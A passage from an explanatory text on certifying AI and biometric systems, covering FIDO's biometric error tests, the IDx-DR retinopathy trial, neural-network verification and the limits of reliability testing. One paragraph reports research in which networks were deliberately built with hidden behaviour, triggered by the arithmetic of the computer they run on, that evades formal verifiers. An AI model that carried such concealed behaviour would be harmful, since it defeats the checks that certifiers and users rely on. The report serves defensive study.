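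If the component cannot store someone's print after three tries, the laboratory records an enrolment failure and recruits another subject. The test may therefore exclude people with worn fingerprints before it measures how often the reader rejects its owner. The laboratory has to report the enrolment failure rate to FIDO, but the certification levels set no limit on it.

### The four levels

FIDO offers four levels of component certificate. The number shows how well the component resists fakes, and a plus sign shows that it passed the larger test for ordinary errors.

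| | Level 1 | Level 1+ | Level 2 | Level 2+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test subjects | 25 | 245 | 25 | 245 |
| Limit on strangers accepted | 1% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Limit on owners rejected | 7% | 5% | 7% | 5% |
| Limit on successful fakes, for each kind of fake | 15% | 15% | 7% | 7% |
| Vendor's own declaration of error rates | Required | Optional | Required | Optional |

One passage in the requirements contradicts this table by applying the 1 per cent limit on false accepts to Levels 1 and 1+, and the 0.01 per cent limit to Levels 2 and 2+. The passage must be a mistake, because a test with 25 subjects is far too small to support a limit of 0.01 per cent. A real certificate also fits the table. Biometric Update's *Elan gets Level 2 FIDO Biometric Component Certification from Fime* reports that a fingerprint reader from the Taiwanese company Elan earned Level 2 against a false-accept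 limit of 1 per cent. The device accepted no strangers, rejected its owners 3.6 per cent of the time, and accepted fewer than 1 per cent of fakes.

A sister programme certifies software that compares a selfie with the photograph on an identity document. Its higher level requires testing with 100 subjects and a false-accept rate of no more than 1 in 3,000.

### How 245 subjects support a limit of 1 in 10,000

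The limit of 0.01 per cent is ten times stricter than the one for the warehouse detector, which needed 2,995 trials without a failure. FIDO can test it with 245 subjects because a false accept involves two of them. The laboratory stores everyone's enrolments and attempts, then uses the vendor's software to compare each subject with all the others. The number of pairs is

245 × 244 / 2 = 29,890

If the component never confuses two subjects, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the false-accept rate. At FIDO's confidence level of 80 per cent, the 3 in the rule becomes 1.61, because ln 0.2 is about −1.61. The bound is then 1.61/29,890, or about 0.0054 per cent (FIDO gives 0.00535), well within the limit. With 25 subjects there are 300 pairs, so the bound is 0.54 per cent, within the 1 per cent limit for Levels 1 and 2.

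The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, but each subject appears in 244 of them. Suppose that one person in 1,000 has a face that the reader confuses with one stranger in ten, and that the reader makes no other false matches. About one pair in 500 includes such a person, so the false-accept rate is about 1 in 5,000, twice the limit. But the chance that a group of 245 people includes nobody with such a face is 0.999²⁴⁵, or 78 per cent. In that case the laboratory would find no errors and the reader would pass.

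FIDO applies the formula more carefully to false rejects. Each of the 25 subjects makes ten attempts, but FIDO counts 25 trials rather than 250 because one person's attempts tend to be similar. If the component never rejects an owner in the test, the bound is 1.61/25, or 6.4 per cent, just within the 7 per cent limit.

### When the component makes some errors

Most components make at least a few errors, and the zero-failure formula then no longer applies. FIDO requires a method called the bootstrap, which estimates how much the result might have changed if the laboratory had happened to recruit different people. For false accepts, it works as follows:

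1. A computer draws 245 subjects at random from the 245 in the test. It can draw the same one more than once, so some appear two or three times and others not at all.
2. For each subject drawn, it draws 244 stored references belonging to other people, and a set of that subject's own attempts, again allowing repeats.
3. It calculates the false-accept rate for this reshuffled test.
4. It repeats the process at least 1,000 times and sorts the results from lowest to highest.

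The upper bound is the value that 80 per cent of the results do not exceed, for example the 800th smallest of 1,000 results. The component passes if this bound is below the limit.

The bootstrap has the advantage of drawing whole people. If one unusual face caused most of the errors, some reshuffled tests would include that person three times and others would leave them out, so the results would vary widely and the bound would rise. But the bootstrap can't account for unusual faces that nobody recruited, because it draws only from the people in the original test. If that test had no errors, every reshuffled test would also give a rate of zero, which is why FIDO needs the separate formula for that case.

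FIDO ran a simulation to see how many errors a component could make and still pass. It assumed five attempts per subject, which gives 245 × 5 × 244, or 298,900 comparisons. (The current rule of ten attempts would double that.) A component with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000 would make about 30 errors on average.

| Confidence level | Most errors allowed | Measured rate with that many errors |
|---|---|---|
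| 68% | 27 | 1 in 11,000 |
| 80% | 23 | 1 in 13,000 |
| 95% | 17 | 1 in 18,000 |

The simulation distributed the errors at random. If they clustered around a few people, as they probably would in a real test, fewer errors would be allowed.

### Is 80 per cent enough?

At 80 per cent confidence, a component whose true error rate is exactly at the limit has up to a 20 per cent chance of passing, compared with 5 per cent for the warehouse detector. FIDO defends this by arguing that vendors build components that do much better than the requirement, because they know that results vary between tests and that failing is expensive.

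This is probably true of most vendors, but the confidence level is meant to catch the others. A vendor whose component is exactly at the limit would have a 20 per cent chance of passing each test, and so a 49 per cent chance of passing at least one of three tests with new subjects. FIDO does not list the number of attempts on the certificate.

Stricter confidence would not require many more subjects. If there are no errors, the same 245 people are almost exactly enough for 95 per cent confidence, since 3/29,890 is 0.01 per cent. Vendors whose components make between 18 and 23 errors in a test like the simulated one would have to improve the component, choose a stricter operating point or pay for a larger test. That seems reasonable for a biometric reader that protects a bank account.

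### What the vendor still declares

A false-accept rate of 1 per cent would protect a phone poorly. If the phone allows five attempts before asking for a PIN, and the attempts are independent, a stranger would get in about 5 per cent of the time. Vendors seeking Level 1 or Level 2 must therefore also declare a false-accept rate of at most 1 in 10,000 and a false-reject rate of at most 5 per cent, based on their own tests with at least 245 subjects.

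The laboratory checks that the vendor's report follows FIDO's procedures and supports the claim. The FIDO Alliance calls such declarations "checklist items" and does not expect the laboratory to analyse them thoroughly. The laboratory also checks that its own average false-accept rate is no higher than the declared one. With 25 subjects and ten attempts each, it makes 6,000 comparisons, so even one false accept would put its average above a declared rate of 1 in 10,000.

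That check can expose a wildly false claim but not a moderately false one. Suppose the true rate is 1 in 5,000. If all 6,000 comparisons were independent, the laboratory would have a 30 per cent chance of seeing no errors. If each subject's ten attempts always gave the same result, the comparisons would amount to only 600, and that chance would rise to 89 per cent. The real chance is between the two.

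At Levels 1 and 2, then, an independent laboratory has established a limit of 1 per cent, and the stricter figure of 1 in 10,000 depends mainly on the vendor's own claim. A bank could easily overlook this. FIDO runs a database that banks and other services can consult when deciding which devices to trust. The FIDO Alliance's *Biometric Component Certification Process and Requirements* lists the false-accept and false-reject rates in that database as self-attested. A bank that wants a laboratory's evidence for 1 in 10,000 should look for the plus sign.

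### Gelatine fingers and paper masks

The false-accept test covers only what FIDO calls zero-effort impostors, people who present their own finger or face. A separate test covers impostors who present a fake, such as a copy of the owner's fingerprint. The laboratory makes 14 kinds of fake for each of 15 subjects and presents each fake ten times, which gives 150 attempts per kind and 2,100 in all.

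Six of the kinds must be easy enough for an amateur to make in a day, such as a photograph on a phone screen or a printed fingerprint. The other eight take some skill and up to a week to make. They include gelatine fingers, paper masks and cheap deepfake videos made from several images of the owner. Four of these eight must be tailored to the component's technology. The component must stay within the limit for every kind.

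Here FIDO applies the limit to the raw result, without a confidence bound. A component meets the 7 per cent limit if no kind of fake succeeds more than 10 times in 150 attempts, and the 15 per cent limit if none succeeds more than 22 times. If one kind of fake has a true success rate of 9 per cent, and the attempts are independent, there is still about a 20 per cent chance that it will have 10 or fewer successes in the test.

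The laboratory also has to give the vendor its recipes and materials for the fakes well before the test. This lets the vendor object to anything unfair, but also lets it prepare for those fakes. A pass is therefore weaker evidence about fakes the vendor has not seen. The test also leaves out the hardest kinds, such as silicone masks, 3D-printed faces and the most sophisticated deepfakes.

### What the FIDO certificate leaves out

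The certificate identifies the company, the component and its version, the type of biometric, the test environment, the level, the limit on fakes, the versions of the rules and the date of the laboratory's evaluation. This is most of what a complete claim needs, but the main omission is the measured result. That result is in the laboratory's report, which only the vendor may show to outsiders. Elan's figures are public, but another vendor could barely pass, receive the same certificate and keep its figures private.

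A component can also be certified without evidence that it works equally well for everyone. The quotas ensure that the test includes people of different ages and skin tones, but the limits apply to the whole group. An optional test, available only with 245 subjects, requires a false-reject rate below 6 per cent in every age, gender and skin-tone group. FIDO chose 6 per cent so that chance alone would rarely make a group look worse than the rest, which protects vendors from false alarms more than it protects users from missed problems. The optional test does not cover false accepts, so a face reader that often confused strangers of one skin tone could still pass it.

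Some gaps depend on how people use the component. If someone enrols several fingers and can unlock the phone with any of them, a stranger has more prints to match. FIDO calculates the combined false accept rate as 1 − (1 − f)ᴮ, where f is the declared rate for one finger and B is the number of fingers. This combined rate must be at most 1 in 10,000, so a vendor that declares 1 in 50,000 can allow five fingers, while one that declares 1 in 10,000 can allow only one.

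### The IDx-DR trial

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and cause blindness. Doctors can treat this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, if they find it early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations. IDx-DR analyses four photographs of the retina, which no doctor has to look at first, and reports whether the patient has more than mild disease and should see a specialist.

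*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the study on which the FDA based its decision. In 2017, the researchers enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten American primary care clinics. Clinic staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. Specialist photographers then took wider and more detailed pictures of the same eyes, and three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded those without knowing what IDx-DR had reported.

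IDx, which makes the software, paid for the trial. To prevent IDx from influencing the result, an outside firm locked the software before the trial and denied the company access to the software, images and results until the data were final. This is stronger protection than most AI evaluations have, and IDx didn't have to give up ownership of the study.

The researchers could analyse 819 patients. Of the other 81, eight did not complete the procedures, 40 lacked a complete expert grading, and 33 had photographs that IDx-DR rejected as too poor to use. Partway through the trial, the researchers had deliberately recruited some people with high blood sugar to get enough patients with the disease.

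| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Share of patients with the disease whom IDx-DR flagged | Share of patients without it whom IDx-DR cleared |
| Count | 173 of 198 | 556 of 621 |
| Estimate from the statistical model | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| 95% confidence interval | 81.8% to 91.2% | 88.3% to 92.7% |
| Published goal | 85% | 82.5% |
| Rate the trial had to rule out | 75% | 77.5% |

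The model's estimates differ slightly from the raw percentages, 87.4 and 89.5. The specificity estimate differs mainly because it is corrected for the extra patients with high blood sugar.

### Which figure had to clear 85 per cent?

Abràmoff and colleagues write that IDx-DR exceeded its goals of 85 per cent sensitivity and 82.5 per cent specificity. Its estimated sensitivity was above the goal, but the lower end of the confidence interval is 81.8 per cent, so the trial did not establish that IDx-DR finds at least 85 per cent of cases. By a rough calculation, IDx-DR would have had to flag about 179 of the 198 patients for the trial to establish that, six more than it did. For specificity, even the lower end of the interval is above the goal.

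The formal statistical test used lower figures. To succeed, the trial had to show with 97.5 per cent confidence that sensitivity was above 75 per cent and specificity above 77.5 per cent, and it did. The researchers planned the trial's size by assuming true rates of 85 and 82.5 per cent. They say these figures reflected the FDA's requirements and the number of patients they expected to enrol. The second reason is weak, because the number of patients available has no bearing on how many missed cases are tolerable.

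The comparison with doctors is a better argument for accepting the result. In earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found 33 to 73 per cent of cases by the same standard. IDx-DR also flagged 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease. Most of its misses were therefore milder cases, which a later screening might still catch in time.

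IDx-DR's measured sensitivity also depends on how one counts the patients whom the researchers could not analyse. When Abràmoff and colleagues assumed that IDx-DR was wrong about all 40 patients without a complete expert grading, its sensitivity fell to 80.7 per cent, which still ruled out a true sensitivity of 75 per cent. Ten of the 33 patients with unusable photographs had the disease. If those ten count as misses, IDx-DR found 173 of 208 cases, or 83 per cent. If their doctors refer them to a specialist, as the instructions advise when a retest is not possible, the figure is 183 of 208, or 88 per cent. How well IDx-DR protects patients therefore depends partly on what the clinic does when the software gives no answer.

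### Permission to sell is not a certificate

Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces the FDA's summary of its April 2018 decision. No standard existed for software of this kind, so the FDA based its decision on a judgement that the probable benefits of IDx-DR outweighed the probable risks. It also created a new class of device, with rules for later products to follow. Under those rules, the maker must give confidence intervals for every performance measure and summarise the results on the label. A doctor who buys IDx-DR can therefore read its measured error rates, whereas a bank can see the error rates behind a FIDO certificate only if the vendor agrees.

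The permission covers only adults who have diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy, and only photographs from one model of camera, the Topcon NW400. To check whether the operator or the individual camera affected the result, researchers also photographed 24 patients ten times each, using three operators and two cameras of that model. IDx-DR gave the same result all ten times for 23 of the patients, and nine times out of ten for the other.

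### IDx-DR outside the trial

An almost identical version of the software had detected 97 per cent of cases in an earlier laboratory study. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to 87 per cent in the trial partly to the less experienced photographers and partly to the stricter comparison, since the experts' images covered twice as much of the retina as those IDx-DR analysed. Later studies suggest that the software's accuracy in other clinics also differs from the trial's figures.

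Unusable photographs were more common in some other studies than in the trial, where IDx-DR rejected the photographs of about 4 per cent of patients. *Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice* reports that it rejected those of 209 out of 1,350 patients, or 15 per cent. One possible reason for the difference is that the trial's staff could use eye drops to widen the pupil, which almost a quarter of patients needed. Among the remaining patients in the real-life study, two retina specialists agreed with all 795 of the system's negative results.

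Leaving out patients without usable photographs makes the software look more accurate. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* compared the software with an ophthalmologist's examination. The software did best at detecting severe disease in patients with usable photographs, with a sensitivity of 94.4 per cent and a specificity of 90.5 per cent. Every figure fell when the researchers included the patients without usable photographs.

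The grading scale used for comparison can matter even more. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Dutch study in which three specialists graded the same patients by two scales. IDx-DR's sensitivity for disease that needed referral was 91 per cent by one scale and 68 per cent by the other. The software and photographs were the same in both comparisons, so a sensitivity figure means little without the definition of a case.

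*Diagnostic Accuracy of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Image Assessment Software* reports that IDx-DR flagged 141 of the 142 patients who needed referral, but also 191 of the 616 who did not. Its specificity was therefore about 69 per cent, far below the 90 per cent in the trial. A clinic with few specialists might struggle to handle that many unnecessary referrals.

These studies used different patients and reference standards, so averaging their results would not give IDx-DR's true accuracy. They do give a clinic good reason to run its own check before relying on the trial's numbers, as hospitals needed to do with the sepsis model. Version 2.3, an update approved in 2022, added no evidence from new patients. According to Innolitics, the maker supported it by running it on data from the 2017 trial, where its sensitivity was 87.7 per cent and its specificity 90.1 per cent. The new version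 does about as well as the old one on those patients, but the maker had known the trial's results for years, so a test on new patients would have been more convincing.

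## Formal verification: what a mathematical certificate proves

Every test described so far samples a system's behaviour. A proof can cover all the inputs in a region at once, including those nobody would think to try. If each pixel of a 100-by-100 greyscale image may change by up to two brightness levels, the image has 5¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variants. That is too many to test, but a proof about the network's arithmetic can sometimes cover them all.

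### The network, the region and the property

A verification problem consists of a network, a region of inputs, and a property that the outputs must have everywhere in that region. For the warehouse detector, the region might be every image within two brightness levels of one recording, and the property might be that the score for "person" stays above the score for "empty aisle". The region can also be much wider. The properties specified for ACAS Xu, a set of small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, must hold over whole ranges of flight conditions.

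A program called a verifier then tries to determine whether the property holds. It may prove that it does, find a counterexample (an input in the region that breaks the property), or run out of time. A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true, and complete if it can prove every property that is true. Certifiers need soundness most, because a false proof is worse than an open question.

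### Bound propagation by hand

Most verifiers work by bound propagation. They start from the range of each input and calculate the range of every later number in the network. Take an invented network whose inputs, x₁ and x₂, are the brightness of two patches of an image on a scale from 0 to 1. It computes

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

score = h₁ − h₂ − 0.25

and reports a person if the score is positive. For an image with x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.3, the score is 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.25 = 0.35, so the network reports a person.

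Suppose each brightness may change by up to 0.05. Then x₁ is between 0.55 and 0.65 and x₂ is between 0.25 and 0.35, so h₁ is at least 0.8 and h₂ is at most 0.4. The score cannot fall below 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15, which proves that the network reports a person for every input in these ranges.

If each brightness may change by 0.1, h₁ is at least 0.7 and h₂ at most 0.5, and the same calculation gives a lower bound of −0.05. This bound is too pessimistic to prove the property, because it combines the smallest h₁, which needs x₁ = 0.5, with the largest h₂, which needs x₁ = 0.7, and no image has both values of x₁. The verifier can get a tighter bound by splitting the region at x₁ = 0.6 and treating the halves separately. The lower bound is then 0.7 − 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.05 in one half and 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.05 in the other. Both are positive, so the property is true.

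If each brightness may change by 0.2, the property is false. The input x₁ = 0.6, x₂ = 0.1 is a counterexample, because its score is 0.7 − 0.5 − 0.25 = −0.05.

Splitting takes a lot of computation in a real network, because thirty rounds of halving would produce about a billion pieces. Better verifiers need fewer splits because they carry formulas forward as well as ranges. In this example, x₁ would cancel out of the formulas near the original image, leaving a score of 2x₂ − 0.25. But no known method is fast on every network.

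### VNN-COMP 2026

Researchers compare verifiers in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools on 3,373 tasks in the main track. Each task consists of a network, a region, a property and a time limit. The networks range in size from about 100 adjustable parameters to about 138 million. Their uses include classifying images, detecting malware and running power systems. The table shows five of the tools.

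| Verifier | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Share of tasks solved | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 94% | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 92% | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 79% | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 78% | 94 |
| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 41% | 58 |

The wrong answers include false proofs and missing or invalid counterexamples. Agate, an unfinished newcomer, had 955 wrong answers, partly because of a late bug in how it wrote out counterexamples.

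The true number of false proofs could be higher, because nobody knows the right answer to most of the tasks. If two tools disagree, the organisers side with the one that claims a counterexample, provided it works. A false proof therefore goes unnoticed unless a rival finds an input that refutes it. On 200 tasks involving two image networks, a tool called ACT reported 200 proofs, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT got full marks because no rival found a counterexample, although it had given ten wrong answers on other tasks. Its 200 proofs may all be right, but the competition could not establish that.

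Some tasks have answers that their designers already know, so that they can catch unsound tools. The winner gave only one wrong answer, on a set of these tasks called SoundnessBench, which the winner's own team had designed.

A certifier should not expect to settle 94 per cent of the questions about its own client's network, because the participants vote on which tasks count towards the main track, and the success rate varies greatly between sets of tasks. The winner solved 38 of the 60 tasks in a set that one organiser selected to include many hard ones. On 45 tasks about traffic signs, no tool proved any property, though the winner found 36 counterexamples.

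### Randomised smoothing

Another approach works for networks of any size or design because it does not analyse the network's arithmetic. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) build a smoothed classifier on top of the original network. For each image, it returns the answer that the original network gives most often when shown copies of the image with random noise added. A small change to the image barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so an answer with a large majority keeps its majority.

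The certification procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the noise level σ, the standard deviation of the random change to each pixel value, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.
2. Run the network on a few noisy copies, say 100, and take the most frequent answer as the candidate.
3. Run it on many fresh copies, say 100,000, and count how often it gives the candidate answer.
4. Calculate a lower confidence bound on the true share of noisy copies that get this answer.
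5. If the bound is above one half, certify a radius. Otherwise, decline to certify.

The radius is

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where p_A is the lower bound for the top answer and p_B is an upper bound for any other answer. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326, because 99 per cent of a normal distribution lies below the point 2.326 standard deviations above its mean. Cohen and colleagues simply set p_B to 1 − p_A, which reduces the formula to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

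Suppose σ is 0.5 and the network classifies about 99,100 of 100,000 noisy copies as "person". At 99.9 per cent confidence, the lower bound is about 0.99, and the radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16.

The formula comes from working out the worst possible network, which Cohen and colleagues prove would separate the two answers with a flat boundary. If an attacker moves the image a distance d straight towards that boundary, the share of noisy copies classified as "person" falls from Φ(2.326) to Φ(2.326 − d/σ). The share is still about 91 per cent at a distance of 0.5, but it falls to 50 per cent at 1.16, so nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

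The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. A distance of 1 allows an attacker to turn one value from black to white, or to change 1,000 values by about 8 levels out of 255. A limit of two levels at every pixel allows a different set of changes, since changing every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by two levels gives a distance of about 3, far outside a radius of 1.16. Buyers who compare two certificates should therefore check that both measure distance the same way.

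The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a supplier that certifies the smoothed version and then installs the original network in its trucks has no certificate for what it sells. Smoothing also slows prediction. In the 2019 experiments, one prediction from 100 noisy copies took 0.15 seconds, during which a truck at 10 km/h travels about 40 centimetres. With so few copies, the classifier declined to answer for 12 per cent of images.

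The guarantee also applies to a single image and holds only with a chosen probability. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, explains that it fails when the random copies happen to overstate the top answer's share. Researchers usually limit the chance of this to 0.1 per cent per image, so among 10,000 certified images, up to ten certificates could be expected to rest on an overstated share.

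### Certified accuracy

Researchers summarise such results as certified accuracy, the share of a test set that the classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least a given size. Cohen and colleagues report these figures for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs:

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the same classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
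| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Larger radii need more noise, and more noise makes the classifier worse at recognising ordinary photographs.

The 49 per cent certified accuracy is an estimate from a sample of 500 test images, with a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. The proofs concern individual images, not the classifier's overall accuracy. Like any test result, the figure also depends on which images the researchers chose, however rigorous each proof is.

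A low figure doesn't prove that the classifier is fragile, either. Its prediction on an image without a certificate may still be robust, because the procedure issues no certificate when it cannot establish a large enough radius.

### Guarantees for each input and guarantees on average

The truck's computer could in principle certify every image as it arrives, but each check would take thousands of runs of the network. In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (November 2026), Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski replace this full check with a faster one that they call a proxy certificate. It approves an image if the network's confidence on a single noisy copy is above a threshold. They set the threshold by running the full check on a few hundred sample images, so that false approvals stay below a limit, usually 5 per cent of all inputs. A false approval occurs when an attacker has changed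 the network's answer and the proxy approves the image anyway.

On ImageNet, at a radius of 0.14, ordinary smoothing used 2,000 runs per image and certified 70 per cent of images. The proxy used 51 runs, 50 of them to choose the answer, and approved 56 per cent, with a false-approval rate of 2.3 per cent.

The saving is large, but the proxy's guarantee is an average over future images, and the error rate can be much higher for some of them. Ordinary smoothing gives each certified image its own guarantee, with a small chance of error. Suppose 5 per cent of images show people in dark coats, and the proxy falsely approves 60 per cent of those and 2 per cent of the rest. The average error rate is 0.05 × 60 + 0.95 × 2, or 4.9 per cent, which is within the limit.

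The limit on false approvals is also a share of all images, so if the proxy approves 56 per cent of images and false approvals reach the full 5 per cent, about one approval in 11 is false. Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge these limitations and the need for sample images that resemble those in use. They suggest the method for jobs that can tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding when to run the computationally intensive check. A certifier of warehouse trucks could reasonably accept the last use, but should not accept an average guarantee where one group of workers might bear most of the errors.

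### Proofs about ideal arithmetic

Most verifiers prove properties of an idealised network that calculates exactly, but real computers round, so their results can depend on the order of operations. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 leaves the number unchanged, so subtracting 16,777,216 afterwards gives 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A graphics processor may add numbers in a different order from an ordinary processor, and the order may vary between runs.

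Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show in *No Soundness in the Real World* that a correct proof about an ideal network, computed with exact arithmetic, can be false of the network that people use. They built versions of a digit-reading network with hidden behaviour that depends on how the computer does arithmetic. The network was right 98 per cent of the time in some computing environments and 0.1 per cent in others. Every verifier they tested missed some of the hidden behaviour. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already shown that rounding errors could make two verifiers give wrong results.

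Those networks were sabotaged. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) investigates how much rounding matters in normally trained ones. For three image classifiers, Murray searched for small changes to the test images that would refute their certificates at the usual radius, and found none. The rounding errors were tiny compared with the certificates' safety margin. When he altered the networks' parameters to magnify rounding, the search refuted between 0.25 and 7.9 per cent of certificates, depending on the classifier, although test accuracy hardly changed. Murray then built a certifier that allows for rounding. It rejected every certificate the search had refuted, and on most of the networks it rejected few valid ones.

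Other researchers try to close the gap by verifying something nearer to the deployed software. File conversions between training a network and verifying it could change what the network computes, so *TorchLean* (2026) uses one definition of the network for both running it and proving properties of it. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) applies general-purpose software verifiers to the network's code. This is harder, and the best of eight tools gave correct verdicts on 375 of 912 tasks. One tool wrongly reported up to 27 properties as true.

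On this evidence, rounding is a minor worry unless the network's parameters came from a stranger, in which case it is a serious one. Even when the supplier trained the network itself, the certificate should name the number format, software library and hardware as part of the target of evaluation. Szász and colleagues do not offer a sound verifier, but they expect that one would have to rely on such details. The competition's organisers already check counterexamples in one fixed software environment, and acknowledge that borderline cases could have different results in another.

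### Guaranteed safe AI

Proofs about small changes to images fall far short of proving that a system is safe. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a way to prove safety, which they called "guaranteed safe AI". It requires a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts a limit on the probability that it does not. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this approach as a priority, along with converting what a network has learned into verified code and building systems from small verified parts.

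For example, suppose that in the world model the warehouse truck moves at 10 km/h, starts to brake half a second after someone comes within 8 metres, and slows by 2 metres per second every second. It then needs 3.3 metres and 1.9 seconds to stop. A person walking towards it at 1.5 metres per second covers 2.8 metres in that time. The two distances add up to 6.1 metres, which is less than 8, and this proves that the truck stops before it reaches the person.

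The proof is correct, but the truck could still hit a worker. Someone running at 4 metres per second covers 7.6 metres while the truck brakes, which brings the total to 10.9 metres. A wet floor lengthens the braking distance, and a person may step out from behind a rack 3 metres ahead. The model also assumes that the detector sees everyone within 8 metres, which still needs evidence from a test such as the 6,000 encounters.

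*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that an agent could learn a world model that is open to formal analysis and refine it through experience. It cites studies in which researchers measured a learned model's error or guaranteed that an improved program would remain safe. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) cautions that a model's accurate predictions do not establish that decisions based on it are safe, because errors in the observations, memory or controls can still lead to unsafe actions.

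*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) raises the broader objection that any sound verification system has limits that no amount of computing power can remove, because individual cases can contain more information than the system can describe. This rules out a universal verifier, but it is a weak argument against the proposal, because engineers don't need to verify every possible system. They can choose designs simple enough to verify, as they do with bridges.

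The difficulty with the world model is more serious, and it grows with the system's freedom to act. For a truck in a closed warehouse, engineers can measure the few speeds and distances that matter. A world model for a chatbot that advises millions of people would have to include how they react to what they read. Such guarantees are therefore promising for machines with narrow tasks and well-understood physics, but a distant prospect for general-purpose assistants.

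### When AI writes the proofs

The labour of writing proofs used to be another strong objection, but AI has weakened it. Murray developed his theory with Claude Code and ChatGPT, which also helped write the proofs in Rocq. Rocq is a program that checks every step of a proof, so a reader need not trust the AI that wrote the steps. Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition without a wrong answer, is also largely the work of AI. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code.

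Rocq checked Murray's theorems, but the certifier that Murray ran in his experiments is a separate program that he did not verify. Nobody has proved that Vibecheck's code is correct either. The competition's organisers would eventually like every tool to produce a proof that a simple checker can confirm. If AI makes such proofs easy to produce, whoever certifies a system could reasonably demand them.

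Even when proofs are easy to produce, people still have to decide what to prove. Murray had to audit the definitions, the assumptions and the main theorems himself, since Rocq cannot check whether a statement expresses what its author meant. Using AI to translate requirements into formal language does not remove the need for such an audit. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents, finds that the translations are usually well formed but often wrong in meaning, and warns that proofs built on them can give false assurance.

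A wrong specification can look sensible. Suppose an engineer proves that the truck brakes within half a second whenever the detector reports a person. A detector that never reports anyone satisfies this property. An assessor can catch such mistakes by writing a few deliberately dangerous systems and checking that the specification rules them out.

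## When testing cannot reach the required safety: aircraft and driverless cars

A laboratory could collect the warehouse detector's 2,995 failure-free encounters in a few weeks. Showing that an aircraft meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, at the same 95 per cent confidence, would take about three billion failure-free hours. That is about 342,000 years for one aircraft flying day and night, or 342 years for a fleet of 1,000. The maker could not change the design during the test.

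### Looking for a way round the arithmetic

In 1993, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli examined the available shortcuts and rejected them in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They used an even stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculated that testers running one copy of a system at that target would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see it fail once. Testing 10,000 copies at the same time would still take an average of 114 years to produce a failure.

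Some engineers had hoped to predict how reliable a program would become by extrapolating from its earlier failures. Programmers test software until it fails, repair the fault and test again, and a statistician can fit a curve to the falling failure rate. In one program that Butler and Finelli analysed, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 repairs, but the last of those faults would be so rare that testers would need about 340,000 years to find it.

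Others rely on redundancy. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, a voting device takes the majority answer, and each version errs once in a million runs. If the errors are independent, two versions will err together only about three times in a trillion runs. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed together much more often than independence would predict. Testing cannot rule out rarer joint failures. If they happen once in 10 million hours, a test lasting a hundred years has a 92 per cent chance of detecting none. An obvious reason for neural networks trained on the same images to fail together is that they all lack examples of whatever the images omit.

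Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that act rarely and that testers can run quickly. If a system makes one decision a month and each decision takes a tenth of a second to test, the testing time falls from a million years to 16 days. A flight-control computer makes ten or more decisions a second, so the exception doesn't apply to it.

Cheap computing has since weakened part of this argument. A company that could run a million simulated flights at once would complete three billion hours in about four months. But these flights would give no evidence about situations the simulator's designers left out, and those are the situations to worry about when the target is one failure in a billion hours. The reliability researcher Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concluded that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively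 modest".

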